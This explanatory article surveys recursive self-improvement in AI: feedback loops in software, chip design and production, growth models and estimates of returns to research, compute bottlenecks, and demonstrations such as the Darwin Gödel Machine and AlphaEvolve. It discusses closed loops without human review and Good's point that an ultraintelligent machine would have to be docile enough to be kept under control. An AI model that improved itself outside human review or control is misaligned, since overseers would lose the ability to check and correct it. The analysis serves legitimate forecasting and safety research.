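# Recursive Self-Improvement in AI Software and Hardware

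## What recursive self-improvement means in software and in hardware

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. An AI system may write code that trains its successor, run experiments, design the chips that later systems will run on, or direct the machines that make those chips. The word "self" can mislead because, in practice, one model usually helps make a different one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back on itself, without implying anything about whether a machine has a self.

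*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

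Good did not say how large each gain would be or how long each round would take. He also treated design as the only work involved, but a modern AI system also needs data, chips, electricity and months of running time. His loop starts only when a machine outperforms people at everything, whereas the current discussion starts with systems that are good enough at some of the work. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, lists the abilities that have made the idea seem plausible after decades as an abstraction: programming, mathematics, research, using software tools, and working coherently over long periods.

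### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training, each of which uses a different mix of human labour, data and computing power, or compute.

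Developers and data workers first collect text, images and audio, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form a network can learn from. In pretraining, the network makes predictions about billions or trillions of these examples and adjusts its weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but must still be adapted for use.

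Post-training then shapes the model, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers alternate post-training with evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves, until they are satisfied with the results. They then deploy the model by connecting it to tools, filters and an interface, and every use requires more compute. The users include the company's own staff, which can create a feedback loop because the people building the next model work with the latest one.

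Sources disagree about which stage of training uses the most compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as only moderately compute-intensive but very labour-intensive, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes pretraining as often the most demanding stage. Genewein and colleagues find that the stages after pretraining have begun to match and overtake it. The balance affects the speed of any feedback, since developers can repeat post-training on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

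AI developers do research to decide what to train and how to train it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging code and preparing datasets. Running one can involve spreading it over many machines and watching for signs of failure. All four activities take researchers' time, and the experiments use chips that could otherwise go to the final training run.

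### Compute and algorithmic progress

Developers can get a better model by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. Compute can be measured in operations, or in chips and the time they run. Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute. For example, Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. Such gains come mostly from many small changes, and breakthroughs are rare.

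Making methods three times as efficient has much the same effect as tripling the number of chips, so researchers combine hardware and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computation that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Each factor is uncertain, and one estimate they cite for the algorithmic factor is six, so the total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

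### Three loops with different speeds

AI can improve each of these factors, and those improvements can lead to better AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, which run through software, chip technology (called the chip-design loop here) and chip production.

| Loop | What improves | What feeds back | Time for one turn |
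|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, code, data and training methods, on chips that already exist | A model that does more or better AI research | Days for some changes after pretraining; three months or more for a new training run |
| Chip design | The quality of each chip | More compute for the models that help with chip design | Many months |
| Production | The number of chips, and the robots, factories and power supply behind them | More compute, and models that design better robots and factories | Years |

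More chips help AI even if the software doesn't improve. Developers can train larger models and run more copies of an existing one, which for automated research is like hiring more researchers. But making chips in large numbers is slow. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, while Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue growth that doubling the number of AI chips takes about a year. Building a new factory takes years.

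Software avoids this wait because developers can put an improved system back into research almost at once (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The paper counts more efficient use of existing chips as a software advance, so AI-written code that makes a chip run faster belongs to the software loop even though the benefit looks like better hardware.

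A full cycle of self-improvement takes longer than a training run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the delay between a gain in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity, and allows for part of the gain being lost along the way. A better model that spends two months in testing, for example, doesn't improve anyone's research during that time. Whether successive gains grow or shrink is a separate question that depends on how fast the research gets harder.

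Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach software first, then chip design, then production. AI companies can record their own work and train models on it. Chip engineers often pass their skills from master to apprentice, which leaves little training data, and they must test their ideas in the physical world. Production also involves mining, transport, construction and factory work. The loops can overlap, because a new chip allows further gains from software designed for it, even after earlier software gains have run out.

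### From a tool to a closed loop

A self-improvement loop can include a lot of human work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) grades systems by who checks the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer asks a chatbot for code and reads it before using it. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal, such as the result of a test suite, determines which changes are kept, while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

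Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in that survey describe systems with a human on the loop. They also describe bounded self-refinement, the survey's term for a system getting better against a fixed outside standard. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also change the standard and the way it improves. Work inside the leading companies matters most here, but the sample can include only what they publish.

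Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, call improvement recursive only if a system revises the procedure that produces its improvements, and the revised procedure then produces better improvements than the old one from the same starting point and on the same budget. An agent that autonomously rewrote its own code every night under a fixed procedure would not qualify, and the quality of that procedure would limit its gains. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a similar distinction, drawn by Duan and colleagues, between a system that only keeps and reuses changes to its own improvement mechanism and one whose successors are demonstrably better because of those changes.

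Much of the public argument over whether recursive self-improvement has begun arises because people use the term for several of these things. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies it to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". In Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*, Socher, who runs the startup Recursive, calls using AI to write code or train a smaller model a very weak form. His full version would have access to everything that shapes a model, from the training data onward, but people would still set its goals and rewards. It is plainest to call the whole process recursive self-improvement and keep "full" for the case that needs no human work.

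By that usage, AI development in late 2026 lies between the tool and the closed loop. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, and at Anthropic they completed 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. People still choose most of the goals and judge most of the results. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reported in July that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist Schlak interviewed, saw verification as the main gap, because a system that cannot tell whether its new version is better may stall after one round.

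*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI assists research, that better AI reinforces that assistance, and that the process could sustain itself without people. Evidence for the first claim is plentiful and includes the large share of code written by AI, but it does not establish the other two, so it does not prove a strong loop.

### What "self-correcting hardware" can mean

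On the hardware side the phrase "self-correcting" covers three different abilities, and only one of them can compound.

Self-correcting hardware, in the strict sense, handles errors while it runs and doesn't need AI. For example, if a bit stored in a memory chip flips, an error-correcting code uses extra bits stored alongside the data to let the circuit find and reverse the flip. Other designs route work around a failed part.

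Self-servicing hardware is a physical installation, such as a data centre, in which machines do the work of technicians by replacing and repairing failed parts. Correction and servicing both add compute by keeping chips running that would otherwise sit idle, but neither can raise a machine's performance beyond what it was designed to deliver.

Machines that make machines are limited only by materials, energy and space. Robots would drive the production loop by building chip factories and more robots. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades, told Schlak that such self-improving hardware is "the ultimate form of scaling on the path to superintelligence".

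Zhou and colleagues found no robot in their survey that met their definition of recursive self-improvement. Robots increasingly carry out tasks alone, they observe, but people still collect much of the training data, diagnose unfamiliar failures and choose which updates to keep. They attribute the difficulty to the physical setting. A robot observes only part of what happened, through noisy sensors, so one trial provides little evidence. Repeating a physical trial also takes time, whereas a failed software test usually takes only a few seconds of compute. Someone may have to reset the scene, and a bad trial can break the robot or hurt a bystander.

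### Three routes of improvement in "From AGI to ASI"

The three loops group improvements by where in the AI industry they occur. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead group them by mechanism, using categories borrowed from human evolution. They study the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), at about human level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is more capable than large organisations of people.

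"Genetic" improvement changes code and designs, including network architectures, training algorithms, chip layouts, manufacturing processes, and robot bodies. It affects how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough compute. Because software can be edited quickly and in detail, while people cannot readily edit their own genes, genetic improvement could matter more for machines than it has for humans since our species began.

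The "memetic" route to self-improvement works through data and is the counterpart of human culture. Proofs, papers, software tools and records of reasoning save effort for whoever comes next, and a later model can train on them or consult them while it works. The popular picture of an AI that rewrites its own code doesn't include this kind of improvement. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself, while its design stayed fixed.

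"Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists free up resources, which the group uses to support more members and specialise further, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's example, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather, no matter what textbooks he had. The case that machines can improve this way is much weaker. Groups of AI agents now gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialists are often the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this route will be major or minor.

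These routes can occur in both slow and fast loops. For example, a genetic change could be a new chip layout in a slow loop or a new training algorithm in a fast one. Weak forms arguably exist already, such as automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

No single measurement can show how far recursive self-improvement has gone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks, which concentrate on software engineering, and that gains on these benchmarks may not translate into faster work inside a company. They recommend using several measures together, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another.

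Theory can identify the conditions under which a feedback loop would speed up or fade, but outside data are needed to tell whether those conditions hold. Demonstrations show whether a program can improve its own code or train another model. Controlled tests compare AI with skilled people on the same research task, or the same people with and without AI. Company records can show how much work staff hand over to AI, but the companies that keep them have an interest in the result. An outside audit can test whether progress itself has become faster. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year before.

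For hardware, case reports from engineers can show whether an AI-designed chip went into production and what gains it brought. Field records from large computer installations give the rate at which parts fail and the number of faults the machines detect automatically. Engineering studies of robots show which repair and assembly jobs still need a person. Surveys show what researchers expect and how widely they disagree. Forecasts combine all of this evidence to estimate dates, and their accuracy depends on their assumptions about the self-improvement loops.

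## Theory: when a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI does more research and so improves faster, but each improvement may also take more work to find than the one before. Economists face a similar problem in explaining long-run growth, and most models of self-improving AI adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the equation's simplest form, the feedback loop speeds up if a number called r is above 1, runs at a steady pace if r equals 1 and fades if r is below 1. Most published estimates of r are somewhat above 1, but they leave out the compute that experiments need, and including it can lower r to well below 1.

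### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling A halves the compute that a given piece of work takes. Let L be research effort, counted in equally good researchers. The model is

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at once. Modellers usually set it at 1 or less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, the same staff makes progress at half the rate once the software is four times as good.

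With a fixed human staff, growth therefore slows as A rises. Now suppose that AI can do all of the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if r is greater than 1.

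If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If β is 0.7 instead, it takes about 1.07 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 45 months in the accelerating case, 60 at a steady pace, and 84 in the fading case. Close to the threshold, the two cases therefore look fairly similar for years. They differ enormously later, because in the accelerating case the doubling times add up to only seven and a half years, at which point the equation gives an infinite A.

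Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the same threshold with identical AI researchers who each write one paper a month, starting with a single researcher. In the case where progress slows, the first three doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 papers. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second doubling needs only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and later ones are even faster. The threshold between the two cases is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

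A fading loop can still produce fast progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year before slowing substantially.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did this for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. It measured effort by the number of authors publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson draw on this and similar estimates for other kinds of algorithm, but their best guess is higher, at about 1 to 4, because the data leave out improvements made after pretraining and gains from new capabilities. They judge, without having measured it, that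 accounting for each omission could as much as double r.

Epoch AI later became more doubtful. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise with counts of papers in three fields and again got central estimates of r above 1. They then measured effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute since late 2022. Compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and training efficiency at 1.1. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96.

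| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models, from paper counts | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
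| Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | | Ho and Whitfill |

Chan, Winter and colleagues use the paper-count estimates to work out a timetable. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it exceeds the usual limit of 1, which implies that researchers become more productive as more of them work at once. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

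All these estimates may credit researchers with some progress that came from having more chips, because software and compute grew together. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. r could therefore be lower with a fixed stock of chips than in the historical data.

Ideas that cross between fields cause an error in the other direction. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves that research out. Ho and Whitfill think research outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly than research inside them. If so, counting the outside research would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise r.

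The estimates also measure how efficiently models are trained, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a trained model runs. The estimates are not independent of each other, because Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's numbers, and Eth and Davidson rely on earlier work from Epoch AI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

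### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for running themselves. To allow for this, economists replace L in the growth equation with a combination of labour and experiment compute, K. With equal weights, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is

F = [½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to F = 2KL/(K + L). If compute (K) and researchers (L) both start at 1, F is also 1. Adding researchers without adding compute then raises F towards a limit of 2, so extra researchers alone can at most double effective research effort.

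| Researchers, with compute fixed | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

This matters because full automation would greatly increase the workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues start from the roughly 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate a day. They divide this by the half a million tokens that a model uses on a day's research task, which gives about 20 million AI researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. If σ were 0.5, as in the example, nearly all of that labour would be wasted.

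Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since an unchanged human staff could then produce an explosion too.

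One estimate of σ is based on how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. σ is above 1 if a company responds to a 1% change in that price ratio by changing its ratio of compute to staff by more than 1%. The basic regression gave 2.58, which would make compute a weak constraint.

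A second version counts experiments close to the size of the largest current AI model, which need more compute as models grow. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wages are estimates. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was a third of training compute, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments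 and only 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the results would change little, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be unreliable.

Ho and Whitfill also consider the middle case, with σ equal to 1. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, a third of λ remains, and all of their estimates of r fall below 1, even the one for language models, which drops from 1.9 to about 0.6.

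Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also choose experiments better, stop them earlier and extrapolate from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

The first of these replies is weaker if efficiency gains also improve the frontier models that experiments need to match. A developer can use a method that trains a small model with less compute to make its largest model better too, and useful experiments may then require more capable models. In that case, the developer can run no more experiments near the frontier than before. Extrapolating from smaller experiments avoids this limit only if AI keeps getting better at it, so that ever smaller experiments suffice. A one-off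 improvement in extrapolation raises the limit on research effort but does not remove it.

A related dispute is whether algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that most past progress has favoured very large training runs. If new algorithms help only at larger scales, capabilities would eventually stall on a fixed number of chips. But researchers may have found large-scale methods because they expected more compute each year. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

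### Tasks that AI cannot do

In the basic model, AI can do every part of research. When it can do only some parts, Amdahl's law gives the maximum speed-up. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of that work ten times as fast. The project now takes 9 days of AI work and 10 of human work, so it finishes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 days of human work would remain, so the project could finish at most ten times as fast.

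But people can move to the work that remains. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95% of research tasks, the existing staff could put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%. If every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law already accounts for this shift. If extra effort on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, the limit on the speedup is higher.

Tadepalli (2026) gives a formula for that limit in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI can do 90% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61 (the value used in the paper's calibration), human staff with unlimited AI help could achieve about 370 times as much as they could alone. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the limit falls to 10 times, the same as under Amdahl's law.

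Tadepalli's model also doesn't assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. It separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more work. A lasting acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 on each, no matter how high the returns on the other are.

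The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate is based on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. Both ranges extend below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so this figure is not quite the probability that an explosion will happen. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

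AI software itself can also contain hard tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential. AI can double that efficiency once, but no further gain is possible. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model depends on, the others eventually account for most of the compute, and the rapid progress turns out to be a temporary growth spurt.

### The strength of the loop before full automation

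Cunningham and colleagues ask how much one generation of AI helps to make the next, so they don't have to assume full automation. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research effort, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better software. If the product is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

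The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If returns to research are about 1, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the feedback loop to keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues base the current figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported producing four times as much with AI. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so output rose by about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is still too weak, especially since the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Determining whether progress has sped up requires direct measurement.

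The threshold also depends mainly on the rate of efficiency progress, which is uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but the estimates listed in the same paper range from 1.5 to 10 times. If efficiency rose tenfold each year while research inputs still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the reported 9% would already be enough.

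### The time each round takes

The growth equation leaves out the delay before a gain feeds back into research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop, changes what kinds of growth are possible.

If no round can take less than some minimum, say a day, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by any fixed date. A can still grow faster than any exponential, but the infinite growth in the basic equation happens only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks this very unlikely. A round can take seconds when AI improves the software tools around a model, but decades when it replaces the technology that prints chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the process and would probably soon run out of improvements.

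Ord finds it plausible that growth would instead accelerate while automation shortens each round, settle at a steady but much faster rate once rounds can get no shorter, and then level off near some ceiling. Nobody knows how high that ceiling is. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by adulthood, while developers were already using close to 10^26 to train the largest models in early 2025. If the comparison is fair, software could become at least a hundred times as efficient before it matched human learning.

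Progress can be fast even if infinite growth is ruled out. As Ord notes, AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the rate never rose again. Ruling out infinite growth does, however, make measurements harder to interpret. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but r can change as software improves, and a few years of data can't show what it will be later.

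### Adding chips and factories

So far the number and quality of chips have stayed fixed. If AI also designs chips, the size of the AI workforce depends on software quality multiplied by chip quality. Suppose chip quality follows the same kind of equation as software, with its own returns, r_c. Each doubling of research effort then brings r doublings of software and r_c doublings of chip quality. The workforce grows by the product, so the condition for acceleration becomes

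r + r_c > 1

Software progress with an r of 0.7 would fade on its own but accelerate if chip design added more than 0.3. The production loop adds a third term, the percentage by which chip output rises when the AI workforce grows by 1%. That term will be small if factories depend on something AI can't supply, such as scarce materials, but even a small term can push the total above 1.

Better chips also weaken the objection about experiments. Suppose experiment compute constrains software research so tightly that AI labour adds nothing to it, while chip design can still use all the AI labour available. Then software alone can't sustain an acceleration at any positive β. But better software speeds up chip design, and better chips allow more software experiments, so the condition becomes r_c · (1 + r) > 1. With r at 1.2 and r_c at 0.5, the product is 1.1, just above the threshold.

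Cunningham and colleagues also include a feedback path through money, in which better AI earns more and its owners spend the income on chips and data. They use a general result by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who arrange the effects of every input on the growth of every other in a matrix. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies a gain, is greater than 1. This version needs five more elasticities, including the effect of AI capability on economic output, for which there is little direct evidence.

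Historical returns to hardware research look high. Eth and Davidson report about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. Taken at face value, either figure would imply that the feedback loop would speed up. But both compare chip performance per dollar with total research spending, much of which went on experiments and equipment that AI labour can't replace. They also include savings that came from larger factories and more practised workers rather than from research.

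The larger obstacle is time. Ord describes an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The whole series of doublings adds up to four years. The calculation leaves out the months it takes to manufacture each new design, which faster thinking alone doesn't shorten. Adding hardware therefore makes an eventual acceleration more likely but does little to bring it about within months.

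### Experiments that could measure the parameters

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of the existing data will add little, and that experiments would be more useful. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improved an algorithm. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would help show whether AI can get around the compute limit by extrapolating from small runs. They would also measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would think an explosion less likely.

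Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labour and compute at random across teams. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The survey would be cheap but probably not very informative about σ. With equal weights, doubling the staff raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. A hundredfold increase in staff, which AI agents make feasible to test, would easily distinguish the two values, since effort would rise about twofold if σ is 0.5 and thirtyfold if it is 2.

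Companies could supply other numbers from their own records. Chan, Winter and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. Judging by Tadepalli's results, the most valuable things to measure are efficiency progress in the newest models and how that progress responds to extra research. Outsiders could run many of the smaller experiments, but testing whether an algorithm still works at the frontier takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

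## Demonstrations: programs that improve their own code and training

The growth models are based on the assumption that AI can improve AI software. Demonstrations test this directly on a small scale, and almost all use the same loop. A language model proposes a change to some code, the system runs the new version, a scorer gives the result a number, and a rule determines whether the system keeps the change. The next proposal builds on whatever the system has kept. The designs differ mainly in which code the model may edit, where the score comes from, and what happens to versions that score badly.

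### Proof before change: the Gödel machine

An early design demanded more than a good score. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. Its goal is to maximise the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

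Here r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the last step. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. Once the searcher finds such a pair, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace all of the old code, including the proof searcher.

This test is hard to pass because a machine that keeps its current code can go on searching and may find a better rewrite later, and the value of waiting includes that chance. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best one available, given the machine's axioms and resources, so the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

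The design is impractical because its axioms must describe how every hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial program does, what earns reward and how the environment behaves. Nobody can write all this down for a language model working on real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent's tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly useful tool helps depends on how the model was trained, and a tool tuned for one set-up can confuse the agent in another.

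Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even in principle the machine must pass up some real improvements. With limited time and memory, it must also pass up those whose proofs are too long to find.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and its scaffolding, the code that supplies the model's prompts and tools and determines what the model does next. The agent may rewrite any of its scaffolding, but the model's weights, the benchmark and the rule for choosing which agent to modify stay fixed.

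The first agent is deliberately simple. It can run commands and view or replace whole files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The child attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt a larger set of up to 200.

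The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The agent that scored highest on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

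Over 80 iterations, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving 20% of the SWE-bench tasks to solving 50%. It gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and it began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best. The run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report that the model use was expensive.

On a second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller, as one would expect after picking the best of many agents on a small, noisy test.

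The improvements also carried over, though unevenly, to models and tasks that played no part in the search.

| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

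In a second version of the system, the original agent made every modification, even after better agents had been produced. That version improved early on and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This comparison comes close to Zhou and colleagues' strict test of recursion, in which a revised improver has to outperform the old one. But it covers only part of the improvement process, because people wrote the rules for running the archive and the agents could not change them.

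### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to improve other programs rather than itself. The user marks the blocks of code that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models then propose edits, each with an exact passage to find and the text to replace it. A search needs thousands of proposals, and scoring one can take around 100 hours of computing (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

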